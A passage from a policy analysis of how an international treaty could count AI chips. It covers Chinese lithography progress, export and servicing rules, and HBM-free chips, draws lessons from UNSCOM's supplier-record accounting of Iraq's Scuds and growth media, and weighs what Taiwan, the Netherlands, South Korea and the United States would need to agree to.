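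Nobody has published the speed of these machines. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* suggests that a Chinese immersion machine would probably manage only a handful of wafers an hour, because bubbles and stray droplets spoil the image when the wafer moves quickly. A commercial machine needs to print about 100 an hour. At five wafers an hour, the 20 machines planned for 2027 could print about 2,100 advanced wafers a month. At 100 an hour, they could print 42,000, nearly as many as SMIC's whole advanced capacity in 2025, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. An outsider who knew only that China had built 20 machines could not rule out either figure.

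For now, the copies still leave some trace abroad because many of their critical components come from Japan. According to Tom's Hardware, supply delays are holding 2026 output to about five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from older ASML machines. If so, ASML's records would still list a machine that its owner had dismantled.

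The AI Futures Project doubts that Chinese machines will matter soon. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML and its customers needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm production. At the same pace, China would reach it with its own machines between 2033 and 2036. A second method, based on the whole industry's history, gives 2032 to 2038. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, by contrast, expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030.

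The AI Futures Project's forecast is a sensible starting point, but it is based on the history of one company, ASML. China may move faster than ASML did because its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, have taken its machines apart and can use AI to write software and run simulations. More importantly, the forecast covers large-scale commercial production. A government trying to evade a treaty's count could accept slow, expensive machines that no company would choose, and might need only a few dozen of them.

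### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The project aims to produce working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 no one had reported that it had exposed a wafer.

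In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, the startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production. Its output is 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use about 600 watts, 40 times as much. A weaker source takes correspondingly longer to expose each wafer.

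Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China's announcements of progress may be partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. The AI Futures Project's estimates for when China will have such a machine run from 2037 to 2044.

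EUV is therefore a smaller threat to the count in the next few years than DUV machines that already work. If China's EUV project succeeded, it would weaken the machine ceiling a lot, because a 7 nm wafer would need 9 lithography steps instead of 34. The project is also a bad sign for monitoring because the prototype had been running for most of a year before the public heard of it, even though many of its parts originally came from foreign suppliers.

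### Selling machines and servicing them

ASML currently needs a license only for its more advanced immersion machines (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The Netherlands and Japan also let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including equipment they could no longer sell there, but American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs.

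The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend US restrictions to allied companies. It would ban them from selling any immersion machines to China's leading chipmakers or servicing the ones those chipmakers already have. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States could impose its own on any machine containing American technology. A related amendment from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require licenses to export to key chip plants or provide servicing there.

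The bill isn't law, but in early December Congress was trying to attach it to the annual defense bill and finish voting before the end of the year, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" ahead of a summit on December 2. The Dutch government insists on making its own decisions about exports and would presumably take the same view of any request for ASML's records.

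Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's advanced machines would all stop working within a year without foreign service. ChinaTalk is more cautious, because the engineers who maintain the machines live in China and could keep maintaining them for a new employer, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might replace the lasers. Chinese fabs are already using third-party engineers and gray-market parts on older ASML machines. Still, ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years if the lithography machines did fail.

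A service ban would make China's chip production harder to estimate, because ASML's staff would leave the fabs, and they provide the only regular outside view of how many machines are running and how hard. China could end up making fewer chips while the United States has a worse estimate of how many. A treaty could instead make continued service conditional on honest reporting. The foreign engineers would then stay, and China would risk losing their service if it misled them.

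### AI chips without HBM

A designer can keep AI chips out of a count of HBM by using another kind of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones. Its memory has the same capacity as the 910C's but half the bandwidth. Huawei intends the chip for processing users' prompts, which depends less on memory bandwidth than generating answers does.

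A perfect record of the world's HBM would miss all 750,000 of these chips, which are equivalent to about 380,000 H100s. Counting LPDDR wouldn't help much, since phones use so much of it. Monitoring advanced packaging plants may also miss the chips. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM, so the chip may not need a plant with equipment like TSMC's CoWoS lines.

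Chips without HBM exist outside China too. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, for example, uses graphics memory and has about the same peak speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. A treaty could still count such chips by their dies, because supplier states could see the fab's records. For dies made in China, SMIC or Huawei itself holds those records.

Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind. But the plans could change if HBM stays scarce, and a treaty that counted only HBM would give every chip designer another reason to avoid it.

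### Fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan

Advanced chip production is also spreading to more places. The United States could admit inspectors to the new plants in Arizona, but each new plant in China puts more output beyond the reach of any supplier state. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is moving into advanced chips with technical help from Huawei, and companies linked to Huawei are building their own pilot lines.

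China is particularly strong in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and JCET and Tongfu are now also building capacity to stack memory into HBM. Much of the equipment for hybrid bonding, the most advanced kind of stacking, is not export-controlled. It comes from only a few companies, including the Dutch firm Besi and Austria's EV Group, so their sales lists could show how many bonding machines China has. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to stack processor dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would make those lists more useful. For the same reasons as with lithography, the lists couldn't show how many AI chips came out of each machine.

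### What would need inspectors in China

The supplier states could establish from outside China how many machines and how much HBM they have sold there, excluding smuggled goods. They could probably also track the number of Chinese-built lithography machines for as long as these machines depend on Japanese parts. Large changes, such as a new fab or a sudden rise in orders for bonding machines, would be hard to hide.

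The resulting upper bound on chip output would be very loose. If SMIC used all 45,000 of its advanced wafers a month for Ascend 950s at 35 percent yield, and had enough memory, it could supply the dies for 13.5 million chips a year, or about 6.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for China's actual output in 2026 is 1.1 million. A bound of 6.8 million could not show that China had complied with a national cap of 2 million.

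Inspectors inside the fabs could narrow this quickly. They would need to know how many wafers carry AI dies and how many of those dies work. Identifying the wafers is fairly easy because a 400-square-millimeter die is three times the size of a phone processor, though some server and network chips are as large and would need a closer look. To find the yield, inspectors would need test records or a count of the rejected dies. They would also have to visit CXMT and the packaging plants to match dies with memory and to check how much of CXMT's capacity had moved to HBM.

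## Iraq's missiles and growth media: supplier records against an unwilling state

UN inspectors have already tested supplier records against a state that was hiding weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Iraq had to declare what it had, and a new inspection body, UNSCOM, had to check the declarations and supervise the destruction. Iraq hid part of its arsenal and destroyed much of it in secret, so UNSCOM asked foreign governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq. Two of the resulting counts are especially useful here, one of missiles, which have serial numbers, and one of growth media, a powder that can only be weighed.

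### 819 missiles

Iraq had bought Scud missiles from the Soviet Union since 1974 and had modified more than half of them to fly about 650 kilometers. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery data for 819 missiles, including the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM also received many reports that Iraq had obtained Scuds from other countries but found no evidence of any. Its final report, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), calls the supplier's data essential and divides the missiles as follows.

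| What happened to them | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi papers |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi papers; outside sources for some |
| Used in tests, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi papers; outside sources for some |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi papers; outside sources for nearly all |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
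| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi papers; remains of 83 engines |
| **Total** | **819** | |

In November 1997 UNSCOM's members declared themselves satisfied that 817 of the 819 were effectively accounted for.

The Soviet list alone would have established much less. If the inspectors had never entered Iraq or seen an Iraqi document, they could have subtracted only the launches that outsiders had observed. Those might have included all 93 from the Gulf War and the launches of the 189 warheads that an Iraqi paper of May 1988 lists as fired at Iran. If so, Iraq could still have had up to 537 missiles by the inspectors' count, four times the 133 it had left after the Gulf War.

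Inspectors on the ground saw the destruction or the remains of 131 missiles, which were only 16 percent of the total but nearly all of those Iraq could still have been hiding. In April 1991 Iraq had decided to keep two-thirds of its remaining missiles. It admitted this only in March 1992, when it said it had since destroyed them. Without inspections, it could have claimed that it had fired them at Iran. It made a similar claim about several of its mobile launchers, which it first said it had lost in the war with Iran.

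Serial numbers helped investigators catch mistakes that a total would have hidden. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, obtained Iraqi papers that listed all 819 missiles by number and had reportedly never reached the UN. The papers accounted for 816. One of the other three was unaccounted for because of an engine swap. A diary recorded that one engine had flown in a test in December 1990, but its remains were found among the destroyed missiles, and laboratory tests showed it had never been fired. The missing missile's engine had flown instead. Possible remains of the other two missiles were found in 1992, one with a partly illegible number, but searchers couldn't find them again in 1996. The Survey Group considered both cases unresolved.

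Iraq seems to have compiled its official account of the secret destruction by interviewing more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, without matching serial numbers. So even where the account was honest, it was likely to contain errors.

### Missiles and parts that the Soviet list didn't cover

In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had accounted for all 819 missiles, but six months later it had to reopen the count. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) explains that Iraq had claimed to have secretly destroyed 89 missiles, while UNSCOM's analysis at the time put the number at 83. Iraq had added the other six to make the totals balance and to hide its tests and the engines it was making itself.

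UNSCOM then tried to count the engine parts, and had more success with imported parts than with those Iraq made itself. Iraq had ordered 305 turbopumps, which push fuel into the engine, from one foreign supplier. It said that 34 had arrived and a 35th had stayed with the manufacturer. Documents showed that all 35 had reached Iraq, and that they had arrived six months after Iraq claimed to have first used them. UNSCOM had no outside record of the roughly 80 combustion chambers that Iraq made itself. Iraq had rejected most of these chambers, but could only estimate how many.

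Iraq said that it had melted down nearly all of these parts, so UNSCOM weighed the resulting metal. Iraq claimed to have melted 77 metric tons of parts and tools, and presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tons. The weight could not verify Iraq's claim because the foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time. Only 24 of the ingots showed traces of missile parts. UNSCOM also never found remains of seven homemade missiles that Iraq had listed as destroyed. Iraq said they had been for training.

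The British government told Parliament in February 1999 that all but two of the Soviet missiles were accounted for. It added that Iraq might still have a few, because it made components and could have removed others from missiles before destroying them (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 February 1999 vol 324 c678W*, 1999).

### 39 tons of growth media

Growth media are the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use them to diagnose infections, and a weapons program can use them to grow anthrax. Iraq denied having had such a program and, until 1995, admitted only to a research project with ten staff.

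In April 1995, UNSCOM described the evidence against this in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). An Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. The hospitals could have used at most one ton in that time.

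The package sizes were also wrong for hospital use. Media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy packages of up to a kilogram, but Iraq's media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM found evidence of more large packages from later orders. The health ministry had also kept buying its usual small amounts. It ordered a few kilograms of two kinds of media only months after the agency had bought more than two tons of the same kinds.

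UNSCOM found about 22 tons of growth media still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it after the Gulf War along with all the paperwork. It said it had sent none to Baghdad or anywhere else without riots. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted it had "recreated" them. Even if the hospitals had met all their needs from this purchase for the seven years to 1994, they would have used only 1.4 of the missing 17 tons.

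On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. The final United Nations report attributes the admission to UNSCOM's evidence about the growth media. *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), an appendix to a report by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, confirms that this evidence included information from former suppliers on both media and equipment. Pressure from UN economic sanctions also mattered. Iraq had said in May that it would discuss biology if the prospects for lifting them looked good. It still denied having put the agents into weapons, and admitted this only in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then declared that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

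UNSCOM had published the number of missing tons before Iraq drafted a new declaration in July, so Iraq knew how much it had to explain. UNSCOM's experts strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for production and media use to account for the missing tons. Inspectors checking a state's AI chips should therefore get its full declaration before they disclose the supplier's total.

### What was still missing in 2003

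In 1998 a panel of international experts concluded that it couldn't verify how much growth media Iraq had bought, used, lost or destroyed. UNSCOM estimated that the missing peptone, one ingredient in the media, would have been enough to produce more than 7,500 liters of the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, compared with the 340 liters Iraq had declared.

Inspections stopped at the end of 1998 and resumed under UNMOVIC in November 2002. Soil samples supported Iraq's claim that it had dumped anthrax at its main production site, but couldn't establish how much. Iraq gave UNMOVIC the first results of a study meant to estimate the quantities in February and March 2003, and the invasion began that March.

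The Iraq Survey Group's postwar search found no Scud-type missiles and no biological weapons. The group concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological stocks in 1991 and 1992, but couldn't document that it had destroyed everything. It also wrote that nobody had ever reconciled the destruction of imported and homemade Scud warheads. These gaps remained even though the investigators could search throughout the country and had captured files and officials in custody.

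A gap in the records was good evidence of a hidden stock in 1995 but poor evidence in 2003, because by then an innocent state was more likely to have left the same gap. Suppose inspectors start with even odds that a state is hiding a stock, and suppose a state that is hiding one leaves a gap 90 percent of the time.

| How often a state with nothing to hide leaves a gap | Chance of a hidden stock, once inspectors find a gap |
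|---|---|
| 10 percent, if it keeps good records | 90 percent |
| 90 percent, if it destroyed things without records | 50 percent |

In 1995 Iraq said the growth media were hospital supplies, but a hospital system would almost never buy 39 tons by mistake and lose 17 of them. In 2003 it said it had destroyed everything hurriedly, without keeping proper records. A state that had done so would have large gaps in its accounts whether or not it had kept anything back. The 1995 gap was also evidence of a past program, which is easier to infer from purchases than a current stock is.

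In August 1998, Iraq argued that UNSCOM should either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that Iraq controlled the most important information, so reversing the burden of proof would invite serious errors. UNSCOM had good reason to distrust Iraq, which had repeatedly said that documents didn't exist and then produced them. In August 1995, Iraq led inspectors to more than half a million pages in a locked chicken house. But if Iraq really had destroyed the weapons and kept no adequate record, it couldn't meet UNSCOM's standard, because by then nobody knew the answers to many of the questions.

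A treaty on AI chips could produce the same deadlock. If a state scraps 20,000 old chips before joining and keeps no list, it can't later prove that they are gone. MIRI's rule on certified destruction would prevent this problem for losses after the state joins, but the parties would need to agree on how large a gap to tolerate for earlier losses. UNSCOM's members made a similar judgment when they accepted an accounting of 817 out of 819 missiles. They were less tolerant of the remaining gaps across all the weapons programs, which the United Nations (1996) called "relatively minor, but highly significant".

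### What carries over to AI chips

Like the Scuds, AI chips come from few suppliers and can be identified individually, since their dies carry unique identifiers. The number of suppliers mattered a great deal in Iraq. One government could supply the whole list of missiles, but many foreign companies had sold chemicals for Iraq's nerve and mustard agents. Some of them never answered UNSCOM's questions, so it could not verify purchases of several thousand tons of these chemicals. It would be much easier to ask TSMC and the three large HBM makers for their records.

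UNSCOM's method of counting components can also be applied to AI chips. Iraq had blown up about 500 aerial bombs so thoroughly that nobody could count them, and UNSCOM asked for records of their parachute tail sections. Each bomb needed one, so the number of tail sections set a maximum for the number of bombs. The number of HBM stacks can set a similar maximum for most AI chips.

The much larger number of chips makes this precedent far less encouraging. UNSCOM left two of 819 missiles unaccounted for, a gap of 0.24 percent. The same percentage of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 would be about 6,600 chips, roughly 400 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. UNSCOM could spend two years digging up the remains of 83 engines, but nobody could investigate each of the 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centers that thoroughly.

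Using a missile also destroys it. Iraq had used or otherwise disposed of 686 of its 819 missiles before the inspectors came, and other countries noticed many of the launches. A chip usually still exists after three years of use, so inspectors have to locate nearly every chip.

Civilian trade is another difficulty. Scuds had no civilian market, so Iraq couldn't explain a missing missile as an ordinary sale. Growth media are a closer comparison because they have civilian uses, but Iraq's hospitals needed so little that the excess was obvious. If they had used 20 tons a year, a purchase of 39 tons would have looked like a two-year supply. Demand for AI chips is so large that a buyer of 100,000 could plausibly say it rents them out or has sold some, and inspectors would have to check its customers as well.

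Iraq's own production was small and mostly unsuccessful, but it still undermined a count that UNSCOM had reported as complete. Inspectors counting China's domestically made AI chips would have to rely on the producer's figures, as UNSCOM did with the 80 combustion chambers, unless they could get into the factories.

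## What the supplier states would have to agree to

To count AI chips, four governments would have to provide records for as long as the treaty lasted, whereas UNSCOM got its list of Scuds when one government handed it over. The records would be about customers those countries' companies still want to sell to.

### Taiwan

TSMC knows how many dies it has made and packaged, and Taiwanese server makers such as Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron know where they sent the finished machines. Taiwan's government can already demand such records for some goods. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an exporter of these goods normally needs a permit, must declare the end user and must keep the documents for five years. Officials can also require the exporter to provide documents on the goods' "eventual movement".

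That power is close to what production accounting needs, but it applies only to goods on Taiwan's control list. The regulations also seem to let exporters with approved internal controls ship to the United States and Japan without a permit, so a tally of permits would miss much of what goes to the United States, the largest buyer of AI chips. The five-year limit is a problem for legacy stock because, if the ledger went back to January 2022, companies could start throwing away the relevant papers in January 2027.

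As of June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan. The authorities could charge suspects only with related offenses such as forging documents, as they did in May after the first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026). In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and the latest chips to its export control list. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips costs about $3.3 million, so the fine would be a weak deterrent. The listing matters more than the penalty for counting chips, because it would let officials ask where the servers went.

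Kung gave no start date, according to 何. On December 6 the ministry said only that it was "reviewing supporting measures", according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* in Hürriyet Daily News.

Much of the push for aligned export controls comes from the United States. In a trade agreement signed in February 2026, Taiwan committed to align its export controls with American ones, according to Thomson Reuters' *US-Taiwan reciprocal trade agreement signed*. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that Taiwan plans to match the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) thinks Taiwan should review the older American listings for itself rather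 than copy them wholesale.

These measures are meant to keep chips out of China. Taiwan has made no comparable promise to report how many chips it sends to the United States.

### The Netherlands

ASML's list of machines is short enough for a few inspectors to check in full. EU law requires exporters of controlled goods to keep records of what they sold and to whom for at least five years, and to produce them when the authorities ask. The Dutch government therefore has good information about the machines it licenses. It has less about the older machines that need no license, and ASML's service logs are not export records.

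The Dutch government has expanded its export licensing gradually. It has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, it began licensing the more advanced immersion machines in 2023, and it added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. It insists on deciding these cases itself, as its reaction to the MATCH Act showed. It might prefer an international inspectorate to another American demand, but handing over company records would probably require a new legal basis.

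The Dutch have also learned how China can retaliate. In September 2025 the economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and in November the minister suspended the order. The episode is more worrying for a government considering reporting on ASML's Chinese customers because the chips involved were cheap and old-fashioned.

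### South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung know how many HBM stacks they have shipped and to whom. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security, not the South Korean government, imposed the limit on HBM sales to China that took effect in December 2024. Samsung could sell millions of stacks to China before then because no Korean rule prevented it.

Korean law focuses more on keeping know-how in the country. It treats advanced memory technology as a "national core technology", and companies must get the government's approval, or at least notify it, before transferring such technology abroad. This law might restrict inspectors' access to test data from an HBM line. A monthly count of finished stacks would reveal much less and should be easier to permit.

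South Korean companies have large plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary memory in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. Until the end of 2025 these plants had standing permission to import American equipment. Washington replaced it with yearly approvals, so it can now put regular pressure on both companies, as Beijing can because the plants are on its territory. South Korea also hopes to sell AI systems abroad together with American companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI exports included in agreements with Japan and Korea*. It would be reluctant to hand over records that either Washington or Beijing wanted to keep private.

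### The United States

The American records cover the chip designers' sales, Micron's memory and the output of the plants in Arizona. American export law also applies abroad. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Since November, a foreign data center has also needed a license to give such a company access to more than 12 million units (about 760 H100s) of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip speed, as 何 reports.

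Export law applies much less to chips that stay in the country. One exception is the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China. It limits shipments of a chip to China to 50 percent of shipments of the same chip to users in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

Applying the rule requires counting American sales as well as Chinese ones, but the exporter does the counting and China has no right to see the figures. American law generally keeps license applications confidential unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, so a treaty would need the secretary's cooperation or a new law.

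### Nuclear inspectors in Taiwan

Most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, and it is not a member of the IAEA, yet the agency's inspectors have worked there for decades. Lack of recognition therefore may not rule out international inspectors at TSMC.

In 1955 the United States agreed to supply Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material for peaceful use only, and kept the right to check how they were used. In 1964 the two governments handed the checking to the IAEA. The present version of the arrangement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), dates from December 6, 1971, six weeks after Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations. On December 9 the IAEA's board recognized Beijing as China's only representative, but the inspections in Taiwan continued. A separate agreement from 1969 covers a research reactor.

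Several provisions would be useful for chips.

| In the nuclear agreement | A version for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Taiwan and the United States jointly report each transfer between them, normally within two weeks of arrival, with the quantity, sender and recipient | The exporting and importing governments both report every shipment |
| Bomb-usable material made in a listed plant counts from the moment of production, and the IAEA's figure applies until the parties agree on one | Chips count from packaging, and the inspectors' yield figure applies while TSMC disputes it |
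| Listed material may go to a third country only if the IAEA's safeguards or similar ones apply there | TSMC's customers may not send chips to places that inspectors can't visit |
| Any party may leave on six months' notice, but some of the material stays under safeguards | Chips made before a party left stay on the register and open to inspection |

The rule about third countries is especially valuable because a supplier state that agrees to it can get inspectors into host states. Malaysia, for example, would have to admit inspectors to its data centers or do without chips from Taiwan. The rule wouldn't help much with a host state that can make its own chips.

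If the IAEA can't do its job, it removes the items from its list, and the United States regains its right to inspect them. China would hardly accept the United States as a substitute inspector of chips. A treaty could instead require the supplier states to stop shipments until the inspectors could return.

The arrangement has adapted well to Taiwan's unusual diplomatic position. It continued after the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979. In 1998, when the IAEA introduced more intrusive inspections, Taiwan accepted them through an exchange of letters instead of a new treaty, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

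It has also depended on American power. Inspections had not been enough to stop Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons program. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of the program, Washington made Taiwan end it and shut down the research reactor.

### Could the arrangement fit TSMC?

The legal form should be manageable. The United States and Taiwan concluded their 2026 trade agreement through two nominally private offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, according to the USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The text the two offices published binds the Taiwanese side to act "through its Designated Representative" and covers details as specific as the permitted drug residue in pork offal. A chip-counting agreement could use the same formula, with the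 inspectorate as a third party.

Getting China to accept it would be harder. The nuclear arrangement was already running when Beijing joined the IAEA, but China would be a founding member of any treaty on AI chips and could object to Taiwan's signature from the start. NTI notes that Taiwan cannot join the ban on chemical weapons, and that is a discouraging precedent. China might insist that inspectors get Beijing's permission for their visits, which no Taiwanese government could agree to. But China would want to know how many chips go to the United States, and TSMC has the best records, so Beijing would have a better reason to tolerate an awkward formula than it had with chemical weapons.

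In 1971 Taiwan needed American nuclear supplies, so the United States could demand inspections in return. With AI chips, Taiwan is the supplier, and the United States can't easily cut it off without losing most of its own chips. The United States still has a lot of influence through tariffs, arms sales and TSMC's dependence on American equipment and customers, but it would have to use that influence for a treaty that also exposed American companies to monitoring.

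TSMC would need to protect trade secrets that a power plant doesn't have. Inspectors could do most of the counting from wafer totals, test results and the identifiers of packaged chips, without seeing a circuit design. Taiwan would presumably refuse to admit Chinese nationals as inspectors. A chip inspectorate could let states reject individual inspectors, as the IAEA does, but China would then have to rely on inspectors from countries it trusted.

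### Why China would believe the count

Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. If its share is the 72 percent given in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it will have about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A 3 percent error in that figure would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Epoch AI attributed to all of China a year earlier.

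China would have reason to suspect such an error. The United States is both the largest buyer of AI chips and a supplier. The Netherlands and South Korea are its military allies, and Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, depends on the United States for weapons. All four supplier states would find it easier to tolerate a mistake that understated American capacity than one that understated China's.

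China could check part of TSMC's list against the chips it imports. But if TSMC had left out a batch for an American intelligence agency, no sample of Chinese imports would include it. Cankaya's proposed tamper-evident record would show only whether anyone had changed the list after publication. China would need inspectors it trusted at the packaging plants, and access to facilities in the United States to check for unlisted chips.

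The nuclear agreement includes an American concession of this kind. Besides its list for Taiwan, the IAEA keeps one for the United States, which covers bomb-usable material produced in Taiwan and later sent to America. The United States promised not to use that material for military purposes and accepted inspections of it. Only a little material was ever likely to qualify, but a similar rule for chips would cover most of the AI hardware in the United States.

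China would have little reason to join a treaty that limited both countries' AI if the United States was exempt from inspection. States have accepted unequal inspections before. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the United States was the first nuclear power to host a visit under the IAEA's stronger rules, while China's and Russia's agreements don't provide for such visits. But little depends on those inspections, because the nuclear powers are allowed to have nuclear weapons.

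### Why Washington would let others report

The United States already learns a lot about China's chip imports from its export licenses and the foundry rule's quarterly reports, so it would gain little from a treaty that only repeated this information. It lacks reliable figures for SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, and only China can let inspectors into their plants. The obvious bargain is for each side to let inspectors count what the other can't otherwise see, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and Magna.

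The United States would disclose less about commercial data centers than it might seem, because outsiders can already estimate the largest companies' chip holdings from public records. The treaty body could publish totals by country and chip model and keep customers' names and addresses confidential.

Military and intelligence sites are a more serious problem. The United States might ask to keep 1 percent of its chips, about 380,000 H100-equivalents, at sites closed to inspectors. Beijing would probably demand an allowance of the same size, which would be a third of the total Epoch AI attributed to China at the end of 2025. The two governments would have to negotiate a number, and inspectors would have to assume the chips in both allowances could be used for anything.

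In practice, Washington has a veto over any Taiwanese count of American chips. TSMC and the server makers have much of the information, and Taiwan's regulations would let officials ask for it once AI servers were on the control list. But the trade deal that commits Taiwan to American export controls also cut American tariffs on its goods to 15 percent. No government in Taipei is likely to risk that tariff rate, or its arms supplies, to give Beijing a better estimate of American computing power.

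### What the suppliers stand to lose

Customers expect chipmakers to keep their orders secret, because orders can reveal to competitors what a company is about to launch. In 2021, during a chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked TSMC, Samsung and others for information about their supply chains. TSMC replied but said it had disclosed no customer's data. It would be at least as careful with an inspectorate that answered partly to China as it was with its most important foreign government. The inspectorate could give some protection by publishing its figures a few months late, since product plans become less sensitive once the product is on sale.

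Recording chip sales needn't reduce them much. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip supply as a binding constraint on building AI data centers, so if TSMC turns away a suspicious buyer, it can usually sell the capacity to somebody else. Individual companies can still suffer. 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026) reports that after the American rule of November 2026, Gigabyte paused some server orders to Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business. Some Taiwanese server makers stopped taking orders from small customers they didn't know, according to 品傳媒's *黃仁勳風暴燒到東南亞！美晶片出口新規11/19上路 台系伺服器廠暫停出貨、三件事要注意* (2026).

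A cap on production would cost the supplier states far more than reporting it would. Taiwan's exports reached $78.5 billion in May 2026, 52 percent more than a year earlier, largely because of AI hardware, according to IntelliNews. Taiwan might readily agree to report how many chips TSMC makes but refuse to let a treaty body limit that number. MIRI's draft treaty includes both reporting and limits. Negotiators would have a better chance of securing the reporting if they negotiated it separately from the cap.

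China can also put pressure on the supplier states. According to 商傳媒, it adopted rules in April 2026 that let it retaliate against countries that cut off its access to important products, and a Taiwanese analyst warned that China could prevent Taiwanese engineers working in cities such as Shanghai from leaving. In June, Chinese officials condemned Taiwan's planned export controls, according to Taiwan Sun's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*. If China signed the treaty, it would have less reason to punish the suppliers for reporting, but it could still threaten them whenever a report embarrassed it.

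### Leaving the arrangement

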